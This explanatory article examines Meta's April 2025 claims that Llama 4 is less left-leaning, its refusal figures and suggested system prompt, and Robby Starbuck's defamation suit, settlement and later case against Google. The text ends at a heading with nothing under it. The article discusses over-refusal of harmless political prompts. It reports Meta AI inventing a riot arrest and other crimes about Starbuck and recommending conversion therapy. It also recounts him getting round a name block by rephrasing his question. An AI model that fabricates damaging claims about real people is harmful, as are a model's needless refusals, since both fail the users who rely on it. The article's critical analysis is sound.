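# Meta's moves to reduce perceived left bias in Llama and Meta AI

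## What Meta said and changed with Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta said that the leading AI language models had leaned left on political questions and that its new Llama 4 models were more balanced. That August, it settled a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. Both moves addressed a common complaint among American conservatives that AI systems treat their views unfairly.

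Llama is Meta's family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text in answer to a user's prompt. Meta publishes the models' weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers, so outside developers can download the models and run them in their own products. Meta AI is a chatbot that Meta offers in WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger and on the web. It runs on one of the company's models, with further instructions and safeguards added. In April 2025 that model was Llama 4. A year later Meta began to replace it with a newer one, starting with the Meta AI app and website. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) sets out the schedule.

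### The political setting

Conservative complaints about Meta AI predate Llama 4. After a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally on July 13, 2024, the chatbot declined to answer questions about the shooting and sometimes asserted that it had not happened. Cercone and Swann (2024) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that social media users, including some Trump supporters, accused Meta of hiding information. Meta had also mistakenly put a fact-check label on a genuine photograph of Trump. According to Business Insider, Trump called the incidents an attempt at "RIGGING THE ELECTION".

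Joel Kaplan, then Meta's vice president for global policy, gave the company's explanation in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024). He wrote that Meta had programmed the chatbot not to answer because models handle news badly when it is about events after their training, and that the company should have updated the responses sooner. The denials that the shooting took place were hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up and presents as fact. Kaplan rejected the charge of bias but acknowledged that people could get that impression.

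In January 2025, days before Trump returned to office, Meta changed its policy on political speech in the name of "free expression". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the company would drop its American fact-checkers, who had "just been too politically biased". The editor of PolitiFact, one of the fact-checkers dropped, objected that Zuckerberg offered no examples or data (Sanders (2025), in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact*). Kaplan, a former adviser to President George W. Bush who had just become Meta's chief global affairs officer, presented the change on Fox News's *Fox & Friends*. *How Fox News learned to love Meta* (Ecarma, 2026), a newsletter article critical of both companies, reports that Kaplan blamed Biden-era government pressure for the removal of posts about vaccines and COVID-19, and that one of the hosts replied that Meta would have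 to "re-establish trust" with conservatives.

Those changes governed what people could post. Three months later Meta used similar language about what its models would answer.

### The announcement and its three figures

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd*, a long technical announcement published on April 5, 2025, discusses politics in a few paragraphs near the end, under the heading "Addressing bias in LLMs". Meta wrote that all the leading models had problems with bias and "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics. It attributed this to the "types of training data available on the internet". It aimed to remove bias from its models so that Llama could "articulate both sides of a contentious issue", answer more questions, and respond to differing viewpoints without judging them or favouring some over others.

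Meta cited no study for the lean or for its cause. Its explanation is plausible, and Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports a related view among experts, who trace much of the bias in language models to training text that is largely in English, particularly American English. But web text accounts for only part of what Meta measured. Ordinary web pages contain few examples of a chatbot declining a request; developers teach models to do that. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the company previously taught models to handle scenarios one by one, in some cases "to refuse to respond". Two of the three figures in the Llama 4 announcement concern refusals, so they probably largely concern behaviour that Meta itself had trained into the previous generation.

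Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% with Llama 3.3, the previous release. This rate does not measure whether the model refuses one side's questions more often than another's, and it counts every refusal as a fault, which some AI researchers dispute. It also depends heavily on how replies are graded. Meta did not specify whether a reply counts as a refusal if it changes the subject or offers a reading list in place of the essay the user wanted.

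Unequal refusals are closer to what people usually mean by bias. A model refuses unequally when it declines a request from one political side but answers the counterpart from the other, for example by agreeing to write a joke about one party's candidate but refusing to write one about the other's. Meta said the proportion of such refusals was less than 1% on a set of debated questions, and called Llama 4 "dramatically more balanced" in this respect. It gave no earlier figure and did not say whether the 1% is a share of pairs, prompts or refusals.

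To illustrate how the two refusal figures relate, suppose a tester writes 100 pairs of opposed requests (200 prompts), such as an essay for stricter gun laws and an essay against them. A model declines one request in ten of the pairs and both requests in two others. Its refusal rate is 14 out of 200, or 7%, and 10 of the 100 pairs, or 10%, are unequal. A later model declines only two prompts, both from the same pair, so its refusal rate is 1% and its share of unequal pairs is 0%.

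Both figures have improved, but neither measures political lean in the answers. In each of the other 99 pairs, the later model could write one essay with conviction and fill the other with concessions, and it would still score 1% and 0%. Detecting that requires comparing the paired answers, as Anthropic, a rival developer, later did. The 10% in the example also doesn't indicate whether the model refused one side more often. All ten one-sided refusals might be of conservative requests, or there might be five on each side.

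The refusal rate also limits the share of unequal refusals. Every unequal pair needs at least one refusal, so if a model declines a fraction *r* of the prompts, the share of unequal pairs cannot exceed 2*r*. At a refusal rate of 7% the ceiling is 14%, and at 2% it is 4%. A developer who cut refusals across the board would push unequal refusals down too, without treating the two sides any more alike. If Meta counted pairs and used the same prompts for both figures, its result of below 1% suggests more than an across-the-board cut, because random refusals at a rate just under 2% would leave nearly 4% of pairs unequal. But the true refusal rate may be well below 2%, in which case an across-the-board cut alone could explain the result.

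Meta's remaining figure concerns political lean, the tendency of a model's answers to favour one side of a debated question. Meta reported that, on a "contentious set of political or social topics", Llama 4 answered with strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. Meta said it intended to lower the rate further. This is the only one of the three figures that deals with the content of the answers, and it is the hardest to interpret. The rate could have fallen from 40% to 20%, or from 2% to 1%. Counting only strong lean would also miss a model that leans slightly the same way on every question. Meta did not report the direction of the lean, so the answers that still lean could lean left, right or some of each. The comparison with Grok is of little help because Meta did not report how often Grok's answers lean, and there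 is no reason to treat a competitor's product as the neutral point.

The announcement contains no prompts, no grading rules and no absolute rate of lean, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. Meta released two Llama 4 models that day, the smaller Scout and the larger Maverick, but did not specify which one it had tested or with what standing instructions. Such details can matter. The same announcement advertised a high score for Maverick in a public ranking of chatbots, but the software developer Simon Willison found that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", a different model from the one Meta had released (Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*).

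### Where a developer can change political answers

Shortly after the release, Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described to Axios three points where a developer can intervene to change a model's political answers: the choice of training data, the later training that shapes how the model responds, and the standing instructions that accompany each conversation.

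Before training a model, the developer decides which sources to include and how much weight to give each. A model trained on more of one kind of newspaper, or less of one kind of forum, will tend to reproduce different assumptions. Meta blamed training data for the left lean, but its announcement doesn't mention changing the data for political reasons.

Meta has described Llama 4's training data only in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, in which a Stanford research centre scores the company's disclosures, quotes Meta's figures of about 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Scout and about 22 trillion for Maverick. The sources were public data, licensed data and material from Meta's own services, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. The centre gave Meta no credit for disclosing how it processed the data,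 or what share came from news, social media or other domains. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta reweighted political sources. The data stop at August 2024, so Meta's looser posting rules of January 2025 did not affect them.

Post-training, which comes next, shapes how a model answers, including its tone and what it declines. In a common method, people or other models choose the answers they prefer from several options, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. If the people choosing favour frank replies to political questions, the model refuses less often, and if they favour one side's framing, the model learns that too, whether or not anybody intended it.

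Meta described a three-step procedure for Llama 4. It trained the model briefly on example answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens those that score well, and finished with a light round of training on preferred and rejected answers. It also discarded more than half of its example data as too easy. In the announcement, Meta presented these choices as ways to improve reasoning, coding, mathematics and conversation, and did not mention politics when describing them.

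In the Llama 4 model card, the technical description that accompanies the download, Meta wrote that it put "great emphasis on driving down model refusals to benign prompts" and worked on "removing preachy and overly moralizing language", as quoted by Stanford CRFM. It used both borderline and hostile prompts in its safety training and rewrote the sample responses to follow guidelines on tone. Another passage of the card, reproduced on Microsoft's cloud catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, describes Meta's AI as "anchored on the values of freedom of expression" and Llama 4 as responding to users "without inserting unnecessary judgment". The wording clearly resembles that of the January policy, though this does not establish that the policy drove the training.

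Fewer refusals and less moralising would be consistent with the figures Meta reported. Meta has not disclosed which political prompts it trained on, what it counted as a good answer to them, or what instructions it gave to the people who wrote examples, all of which bear on political lean. Srivastav told Axios that, beyond anecdote, "little public knowledge exists about what goes into post-training these models".

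### The suggested system prompt

The only political instruction Meta published is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to a model before the user's first message. Meta's *Llama 4* documentation page suggests a template that developers can adapt, and recommends it for reducing "false refusals" (refusals of harmless requests) and preachy language.

Most of the text sets the model's personality. The model should be companionable and confident, notice when a user only wants to chat or vent, and otherwise give thoughtful answers. It must also never "lecture people to be nicer or more inclusive". It may write an essay or a tweet from any perspective a user asks for, and it may be rude on request. It must avoid "phrases that imply moral superiority or a sense of authority", such as "it's important to", "it's unethical to" and "Remember…". The last instruction on conduct is "do not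 refuse political prompts", followed by a sentence allowing the model to help users express their opinion. The version on Microsoft's page is a little broader, covering "political and social issues" and adding that the model can help users find information.

Both versions of the prompt address refusals and tone. Neither includes an instruction to present both sides of an issue, give evidence, or put equal effort into opposed requests. A user who asks for a one-sided essay should get one, whichever side it favours. Banning "it's unethical to" removes a moralising phrase but may not change the substance of the answer. In principle, the prompt could substantially lower the refusal rate without affecting the model's political lean.

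Willison, who picked out these lines on the day of the release, said that system prompts like this sometimes reveal problems in a model's behaviour that remained after training. If that applies here, Meta told the model not to refuse political prompts because it still refused too many. The line may equally have been a precaution, and Meta did not explain it.

Anyone can read this instruction, delete it, or run the same questions with and without it and compare the answers. The effects of the training changes are harder to isolate because they are in the model's weights. Meta did release base versions of Llama 4, which have not gone through post-training, but a comparison with those would show the effect of all the post-training at once. Meta has published neither the political examples it used nor an otherwise identical post-trained model without them. Stanford CRFM concluded that the downloadable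 models appear to have no built-in system prompt, so a developer who adds none runs Llama 4 without the political instruction. If Meta's testers used the suggested prompt, the 2% and 1% figures are for the model with that prompt and may not hold for the model alone.

Those figures also may not describe Meta AI, which has its own instructions and filters. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* shows how much a product can differ from its underlying model. Muse Spark alone wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions, while Meta AI in its default chat mode, which uses the same model, refused 30.3%. The block on questions about the Trump shooting also seems to have been a product decision, since Kaplan described it as something Meta programmed into the chatbot after the event. A test of downloaded Llama weights would probably have missed it.

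Meta repeated its claim of balance for Muse Spark in stronger terms but with fewer numbers. It wrote in April 2026 that it had tested the model against "policies to ensure ideological balance" and found it "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias". It had also turned its guidelines on handling different viewpoints into testable principles, and trained the model on its safety rules and the reasons behind them. It referred readers to the safety report for all its evaluation results. The report's table of contents lists sections on honesty, flattery of users and "cultural and pluralistic alignment", but none on political or ideological bias.

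## Robby Starbuck's lawsuit and the settlement that made Starbuck an adviser

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist from Tennessee who campaigns on social media against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes at companies such as Walmart and Harley-Davidson, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). He previously directed music videos and ran unsuccessfully for Congress, as Wells reports in *Meta hires anti-LGBTQ+, right wing campaigner Robby Starbuck*.

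Starbuck's dispute with Meta began eight months before the release of Llama 4 and at first concerned an older model, Llama 3.1. Most of the details about it come from his own complaint, and Meta settled before any court evaluated his claims.

### The false statements and Meta's response

Starbuck (2025) alleges in *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that on August 5, 2024, an X user replied to him with a screenshot of Meta AI's answers, which placed him at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol and linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Starbuck says he was in Tennessee on the day of the riot and had publicly dismissed QAnon. He then tried Meta AI for the first time and asked it about himself. Its answers included claims that he had been arrested for a misdemeanor over the riot, was a white nationalist, and had spoken at rallies held by the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes,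 all of which he denies.

Starbuck also asked the chatbot what a company should do when its AI spreads harmful falsehoods about someone. The answer included an apology, a retraction, an investigation, new safeguards and compensation. His lawyers turned the list into demands and sent them to Meta the same day, while Starbuck tagged Zuckerberg and other executives in a post on X.

Meta's outside lawyer, Michelle Visser, replied on August 8 that the company was investigating. According to the complaint, Meta AI kept producing the claims. Around then, it told Jim Hanson, president of a Washington think tank, that Starbuck had entered the Capitol and filmed inside. An August 9 email from a Facebook support address advised Starbuck's lawyer to contact "the party responsible for posting the content", as though another user had written it.

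In a phone call on August 23, Visser said that Meta had made "enhancements" to stop inaccurate answers about Starbuck and considered the matter closed. But Starbuck alleges that in early December a relative and a colleague each received answers that again said he was at the riot, and that the colleague's answers also mentioned a misdemeanor charge.

By April 2025 Meta AI's website was answering questions that named Starbuck with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." Like the earlier block on questions about the Trump shooting, this block did not necessarily change the underlying model. Starbuck easily got round it by asking who had changed DEI policy at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI gave his name, and its answer to his next prompt repeated the claim about the riot.

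The block also did not stop Meta AI's voice feature from answering questions about Starbuck. On or around April 21, a colleague of his asked it about him and heard that he had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over January 6 and had promoted Holocaust denial. Starbuck recorded his own conversation with the feature, which repeated both claims. He asked whether, given this information, he was fit to be around children, and one of the answers was "Authorities should consider removing parental rights to protect them." Because his question asked for a judgment based on the chatbot's earlier errors, the exchange shows how one false statement can lead to others, but it is weaker evidence of what Meta AI would have told an ordinary user unprompted.

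Starbuck blames the repetition on false information that Meta left in its training data, but the problem probably did not start there. He alleges that no article or court record had ever connected him with the riot. If so, Meta had no such document to delete. A language model can generate a false connection from looser associations, such as one between conservative activists and January 6, and correcting that is harder than removing a source. The complaint does not identify the model behind the voice feature, so it is unclear whether Llama 4 produced the April answers.

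### The legal case

Starbuck sued Meta on April 29, 2025, in Delaware, where the company is incorporated, on a single count of defamation per se. Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to someone other than its subject, that harms the subject's reputation. The "per se" form covers statements that are damaging on their face, such as a false accusation of a crime, and the plaintiff does not have to prove specific financial losses.

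The count covered the claims about the riot, the misdemeanor and the guilty plea. It left out the Holocaust denial claim and the remarks about Starbuck's children, although his lawyers' press release, *Starbuck v. Meta* (Dhillon Law Group, 2025), included both.

Starbuck could not base his defamation claim on answers he obtained himself, because defamation requires that someone else receive the statement. He therefore relied on six occasions between August 8, 2024 and April 21, 2025 when Meta AI gave the false answers to colleagues, a relative or Hanson. All six came after his first warning to Meta.

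The warning matters because a plaintiff must also show fault. Starbuck alleged negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and pointed out that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had searched for evidence of the riot claim and found none. The comparison is not quite fair because both chatbots cited Meta AI's error, so they were responding after the controversy became public. Their answers do not show what they would have produced in August 2024.

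Under the standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public figures suing for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice" rather than just negligence. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it does not require ill will. The people at the company who were responsible for the publication must have had this knowledge, so information stored in the model does not count. Starbuck listed seven notices that he or his lawyer sent to Meta's executives and lawyers between August 5 and August 16, 2024. He argued that Meta knew from then on that the claims were false and still let its chatbot repeat them.

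This is a serious argument, but Meta may have known that an earlier answer was false without knowing that the chatbot would give it again. Meta could have replied that it believed its August changes had worked, in which case the December answers would be evidence that the fix had failed. The list of notices ends on August 16, so it includes none about the December answers. The April statements look harder for Meta to defend, because by then it was blocking Starbuck's name on the website while the voice feature still answered questions about him.

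Starbuck put his losses at more than $5 million. He also asked for punitive damages and an order barring Meta from repeating the statements. He said the false claims had led to death threats, lost advertising and refusals by several insurers. Some of these links were speculative. For example, he alleged only "on information and belief" that the insurers had relied on Meta AI, meaning that he believed it but could not yet prove it.

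By Starbuck's account, Visser answered the accusations in the August call by saying that Meta AI's disclaimer covered possible inaccuracies and that other AI tools had given similar responses. Starbuck replied that he knew of no tool that had made the riot claims before Meta AI, and that any others must have learned them from it. If Visser was right, the errors may reflect a weakness of language models in general more than a problem specific to Meta, though that would not make them harmless. After Starbuck sued, Kaplan apologised to him publicly on X and acknowledged that Meta's fix had not solved the underlying problem.

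No court ruled on any of these points. A Georgia decision from May 2025, *Walters v. OpenAI*, suggests how a court might have approached them. The court ruled for OpenAI because evidence showed that the user had seen disclaimers, and because the plaintiff could not show that anyone at the company could have known the answer would probably be false. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware ruling on Starbuck's later suit, distinguished *Walters* partly because Starbuck said he had warned Google beforehand. Starbuck could have made the same argument against Meta.

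The settlement also left unresolved whether Section 230 applied. This American law generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Starbuck's lawyers argued in their first letter that it did not apply because Meta's own system had written the statements.

### False statements and political lean

Starbuck sued over hallucinations about himself, which are a different fault from political lean. A model that invented crimes equally often for activists on the left and right would be unreliable but not partisan, while one could still argue one side of the abortion debate better than the other even if it got every biographical fact right. A false arrest record would not have affected any of Meta's three figures for Llama 4.

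The two faults can overlap. If a model invented damaging facts about conservatives more often than about comparable progressives, that would be a form of political bias. A tester could check for this by asking the same biographical questions about matched groups from each side, checking the answers against public records and comparing the error rates. Starbuck offered no such comparison in his complaint against Meta. Some of the voice feature's advice sounds political, such as a recommendation that employers look for candidates "with more inclusive values", but Starbuck had asked for advice based on the false claims, and there is no equivalent conversation about a left-wing activist to compare it with.

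The complaint does include bias among the things Starbuck wanted Meta to address. In paragraph 130, Starbuck writes that when he first learned of the statements, he hoped to negotiate several changes, including a simple way to report errors and a study of why Meta AI hallucinates. He also wanted "a bipartisan system of checks and balances" over training data, so that it would not produce disproportionate falsehoods about any political ideology, and he wanted the data open to independent review. The letter his lawyers sent on August 5, 2024, which is attached to the complaint, does not include this request. Its four demands were about defamation: an apology, removal of the false information, an investigation with a public explanation, and compensation. Starbuck may have raised political bias elsewhere.

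In paragraph 138, Starbuck alleges that Henry Rogers, whom he identifies as Meta's head of public policy, sent him a direct message on April 4, 2025, asking him to help "amplify" changes in company policy. Meta released Llama 4 the next day, but the paragraph does not specify which changes Rogers meant, and they may have had nothing to do with AI. Starbuck used the message to argue that Meta cared about its own public image while neglecting his. If his account is accurate, someone at Meta saw him as a useful way to reach a conservative audience even before he sued.

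### The settlement

Starbuck and Meta announced their settlement on August 8, 2025, a little over three months after he sued. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that under its terms he became a consultant to Meta, working with its Product Policy team on political bias and hallucinations. In a joint statement, they said they had resolved the matter "to our mutual satisfaction". They also said Meta had made "tremendous strides" in improving accuracy and reducing ideological and political bias since it began engaging with Starbuck, and that they would work together on both problems "in the coming months".

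The statement gives no measurements to support the claim of progress and does not identify any change to Meta AI. It also emphasizes political bias more than the lawsuit did. The lawsuit was about invented crimes, but the agreement puts ideological bias before hallucination. Starbuck told Fox News Digital that he would be "a voice for conservatives" in the role. He also said that he wanted to protect Americans of every political stripe from ideological bias.

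Neither the settlement agreement nor its financial terms are public, so it is unclear whether Meta paid Starbuck damages, a consulting fee, both or neither.

When he sued, Starbuck said that any settlement must commit Meta to "long-term changes to protect everyone from AI-driven defamation", in the words of the Dhillon Law Group press release. The consulting role might have helped bring about such changes, depending on what Meta agreed to in private. His lawyer, Krista Baughman, wanted a precedent for responsible AI development, which the settlement could not set because it produced no ruling. The settlement also ended the prospect of discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. That evidence might have shown why Meta AI kept repeating the claims and what the August "enhancements" were.

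### The adviser's role since August 2025

There appears to be no public account of what Starbuck has done in the role. The phrase "in the coming months" suggests a temporary arrangement, but neither side gave an end date, and it is unclear whether he still advised Meta in 2026. There is also no public sign that he could approve or block changes, see training data or direct Meta's staff. Starbuck told Fox News Digital that he was "laser focused" on ensuring the use of the highest-quality training materials, but this does not establish that Meta gave him any say over them.

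No published result, such as a test, a revised guideline or a change to a model, appears to be credited to Starbuck. He may still have had influence, since companies rarely publish the advice they get from consultants, but outsiders cannot attribute any later change in Meta's models to him. His consulting cannot explain the balance that Meta claimed for Llama 4 in April 2025, four months before his appointment.

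### The suit against Google

Starbuck's next case, against Google, has a much fuller record. His lawyers wrote to the company on July 31, 2025, eight days before the Meta settlement, and he sued it in the same Delaware court on October 22. Starbuck (2025), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, alleges that Google's chatbots invented accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and a shooting, and cited news articles that do not exist. He lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025, several of which again place him at the Capitol riot. If the allegations are accurate, Meta's models were not the only ones to make this mistake, but the statements came a year after Meta AI's errors, so they do not confirm what Visser said about other AI tools in August 2024.

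In this suit, Starbuck bases his argument for actual malice partly on political bias. He alleges that in 2023 Google's chatbot Bard wrote arguments for executing him but refused to write one for executing "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. That would be an unequal refusal, but it is only one pair of requests, and the complaint does not give the wording of the request about Starbuck, so readers cannot tell how closely the two matched.

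His more striking evidence is an answer from Gemini, Bard's successor, that attributed the falsehoods to "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced the answer. The answer is doubtful either way, because a language model has no dependable knowledge of its developers' motives and, according to Starbuck's own complaint, the same system made up articles and accusers.

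Judge Meghan Adams nevertheless refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026. At that stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether he could possibly win, and Adams expressed no view on whether the allegations were true. She would not rule out, before discovery, that Google's AI could examine its own programming and report on it accurately. She left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later because the court did not yet have evidence of which users had seen which warnings. The ruling also does not settle whether a chatbot's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed that it can for the purposes of its motion only.

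## How supporters and critics read the two moves

### The case for Meta's changes

Conservatives cared about Meta AI's politics partly because it has a very large audience. Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that a billion people used it each month, though Duffy reports for CNN in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that it is unclear how Meta measures this. Even a slight lean could matter at that scale if it were the same in every conversation. Many conservatives also distrusted the companies that make such products. When Kaplan appeared on *Fox & Friends* in January 2025, the co-host Steve Doocy told him that "Big Tech companies have leaned to the left", according to Ecarma. Three months later, Meta wrote much the same about language models in its Llama 4 announcement, which conservatives could read as an admission.

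They could also point to ChatGPT, which Fox Business reports once refused requests to praise Trump but accepted requests to praise Kamala Harris or Joe Biden. A person can object to this unequal treatment without thinking that Trump deserves praise. Axios recalls that when Meta and Google tried to counteract bias in their image generators, the tools produced Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Conservatives took such images as a sign that developers were already adjusting their systems for political reasons, in a direction conservatives disliked.

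Some observers outside the conservative movement accept part of the conservative criticism. The Washington think tank Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* concludes that chatbots "have historically skewed liberal, and sometimes deliberately so". It also calls political pressure to make them lean conservative "an alarming development".

Starbuck's supporters also argued that a victim of the system's errors can help to find them. By his account, he and a colleague had found the gaps in Meta's block on his name, which gives the argument some support. In *Robby Starbuck Paints a Horrifying Picture of What Americans Will Suffer* (O'Neil, 2025), an article for the conservative Daily Signal, he warned that similar falsehoods would cost other people mortgages, jobs and custody of their children. In his apology, Kaplan called the errors "unacceptable" and said he was working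 with the product team to find out how they happened. After the settlement, Starbuck told CNBC that he had wanted "to fix the problem for everybody", and told Fox News Digital that his work with Meta could become an industry standard.

### The case against them

Critics thought Meta was adjusting its product to suit a new government. Meta had promoted Kaplan and dropped its fact-checkers, and Duffy recounts that it had also put Trump's ally Dana White on its board in 2025. The Llama 4 statement and Starbuck's appointment seemed to them like further attempts to please the government. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* concluded that Zuckerberg saw a chance to win Trump's favour and was "doing what is politically expedient".

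*Meta's Right Turn*, an essay in the media critic Parker Molloy's newsletter, compares the episode to "working the refs", in which a coach complains about every call in the hope of getting the next close one. In Molloy's account, conservatives have used complaints of liberal bias in this way for decades, and companies respond by favouring them. The comparison explains how a correction could overshoot even if nobody at Meta intended it to. But it assumes that the referee was fair to begin with. If the earlier models did treat conservatives worse, some of the complaints were accurate, and the comparison doesn't help identify which ones.

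Critics also objected to Meta's choice of which bias to address. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* contrasted the company's concern about left-leaning answers with "mountains of research" showing that AI systems discriminate by race, gender and nationality. Gizmodo mentioned image recognition that works less well on people of colour and image generators that sexualise women. Molloy thought it telling that Meta had picked the kind of bias that "just happens to align with powerful political interests".

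Meta could fairly answer that work on political lean does not prevent work on discrimination, and that a few paragraphs in a product announcement are not a full account of its research. But the critics have some basis for saying that Meta narrowed the meaning of bias, since it gave those paragraphs a general heading about bias and then discussed only political and social viewpoints. Political lean and discrimination also need separate tests. A model could write equally good essays for and against affirmative action and still rate a job application lower because of the applicant's name.

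### Whether Meta's motive matters

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Axios that the Llama 4 statement was "a pretty blatant ideological play" to make overtures to the Trump administration. Meta presented the changes as correcting a lean learned from internet text, and according to Fox Business it described reducing political bias as a longstanding goal. These explanations are compatible, because a company can believe its product has a fault and also time the announcement of the fix to please the president.

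In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against "woke" AI, giving AI companies another reason to care about perceived bias. Duffy reports that the order prohibits the government from buying AI "infused with partisan bias or ideological agendas such as critical race theory" and directs developers to prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry. Experts told CNN that it would be hard to determine what counts as bias.

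The Llama 4 announcement came three months before the order, so the order cannot have prompted it, although Meta may have expected such an order. Meta settled with Starbuck a few weeks after the order. By then, any company that hoped to sell models to the government had a commercial reason to look politically neutral, and an outspoken conservative adviser might help. No public evidence shows that Meta created the role for this reason, and wanting to end an embarrassing lawsuit would be enough to explain the settlement.

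Meta's political staffing in autumn 2026 looks more like opportunism than a conversion to the right. *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (Allen, 2026) broke the news of Kaplan's departure on October 20. *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) noted that the departure came just before an expected Democratic wave that threatened technology companies with more scrutiny. Meta had meanwhile been recruiting and promoting people from both parties. *Meta hires bipartisan political team* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarises an Axios report that names seven of them, including a longtime aide to the Democratic congressman Jim Clyburn and a former senior official on Trump's 2024 campaign. Three of the seven come from Democratic politics and four from Republican politics. Meta also spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

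Some observers doubt that Meta is moving to the centre. In *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta* ("The new power players at Meta"), published on the German site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) writes that the company's new leaders have excellent contacts with the Trump administration and are there to push its AI infrastructure projects through politically. But these are lobbyists and executives, and nothing connects them with how Meta trains its models. A more direct test would be to ask successive Meta models the same political questions as power in Washington changes hands. If the answers shifted with the elections, that would strongly support Hanna's reading.

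Even if Hanna is right about April 2025, that would not make the correction wrong. Ending an unequal refusal is an improvement whether the developer does it out of fairness, fear or greed, and a sincere developer could still make a model worse. People can check whether Llama 4 treats opposed requests alike by comparing its answers, without knowing what Zuckerberg wanted.

Motive does affect how far readers can trust Meta's account, because outsiders cannot repeat its tests. A company that wants to please the government has a reason to exaggerate and to look harder for the faults the government complains about than for others. It also has little reason to report that it has gone too far. This is grounds for independent testing more than for assuming the opposite of what Meta said.

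### Whether fewer refusals are an improvement

Meta listed a lower refusal rate on political and social topics among its achievements. Jesse Dodge, a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that he did not know "why they would advertise that it refuses a lot less". He said refusals are an important part of making a model usable for many people.

Dodge did not say which refusals he had in mind. A developer might reasonably want a model to decline some political requests, such as writing a message that tells voters the wrong election date or a post that abuses a minority. Other refusals help nobody, such as declining to summarise the arguments over a tax bill. A total refusal rate combines the two kinds. The fall that Meta reported could come almost entirely from fewer unhelpful refusals, in which case Dodge might have no complaint, or it could include some requests he would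 want the model to turn down.

Meta's troubles show that both refusing and answering carry risks. After the shooting at Trump's rally, Meta AI's refusals angered some of his supporters, and some of the answers it gave were false. Meta AI harmed Starbuck mostly by answering when it should not have. A model that refused more questions about named people's criminal records would have done him less harm.

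Dodge's defence of refusals is compatible with the conservative complaint about ChatGPT, because a developer could end the unequal treatment by declining both requests. But Dodge and Meta disagree about whether answering more requests is good in itself. That depends on how much harm the extra answers do, and Meta has published no figures on this.

### Which questions have two sides

Meta did not explain how it decides which issues are contentious and so need both sides. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ+ rights organisation, found an example of what could go wrong when it tested Meta AI in April 2025, after the release of Llama 4. The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* quotes one answer: "If you're looking for specific therapeutic approaches, some individuals explore: Conversion therapy." GLAAD said the chatbot also recommended several providers.

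Conversion therapy is an attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity. GLAAD told Axios that all major medical, psychiatric and psychological organisations have condemned it, and that "both-sidesism" of this kind "legitimizes harmful falsehoods".

The Advocate reports that Meta AI added a caveat that the treatment was controversial, which makes the answer less of an endorsement than the headline implies. But the caveat does not really answer GLAAD's objection, because "controversial" suggests that experts disagree, and GLAAD says they do not. Telling the user about the professional consensus would have been more accurate, and more useful to a worried teenager or parent.

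The example is limited evidence about Llama 4 in general. The Advocate's article does not give the prompts, the number of tests or how often the answer came up, and a language model can respond differently to the same question. The article also does not compare Llama 4 with Llama 3.3 or other companies' chatbots. Many web pages mention conversion therapy as an option, so an older model might have done the same. GLAAD showed that a serious fault existed, but how common it was and whether Meta's changes caused it remained unknown.

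Among other critics, Molloy wrote that Llama might present climate change denial or anti-vaccine claims alongside the scientific consensus, and Gizmodo joked that it might argue for treating COVID-19 with horse tranquillisers. Neither reported a test in which Llama did this.

The concern behind these predictions is still reasonable. Some disputes are mainly about values, such as how to weigh a gun owner's liberty against public safety, and in those it is enough for a model to explain both positions well. Others are about facts that evidence can settle, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Many public arguments involve both. For example, people who agree that humans are warming the climate can disagree about a carbon tax. A model could present the case for and against the tax while stating the cause of the warming plainly. On its face, the executive order, which emphasizes historical accuracy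 and scientific inquiry, does not call for anything else, and neither does Meta's announcement. Sorting the cases is difficult because partisans often disagree about which facts are settled.

Writing an argument on request also differs from volunteering it as advice. A student preparing for a debate may need the best available case for a position that the evidence does not support. Someone who asks a chatbot where to find help relies on it for guidance. Meta's suggested system prompt, which tells the model to write from any perspective the user chooses, makes most sense for the student. GLAAD's example seems closer to the request for help.

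### Whether Starbuck was a suitable adviser

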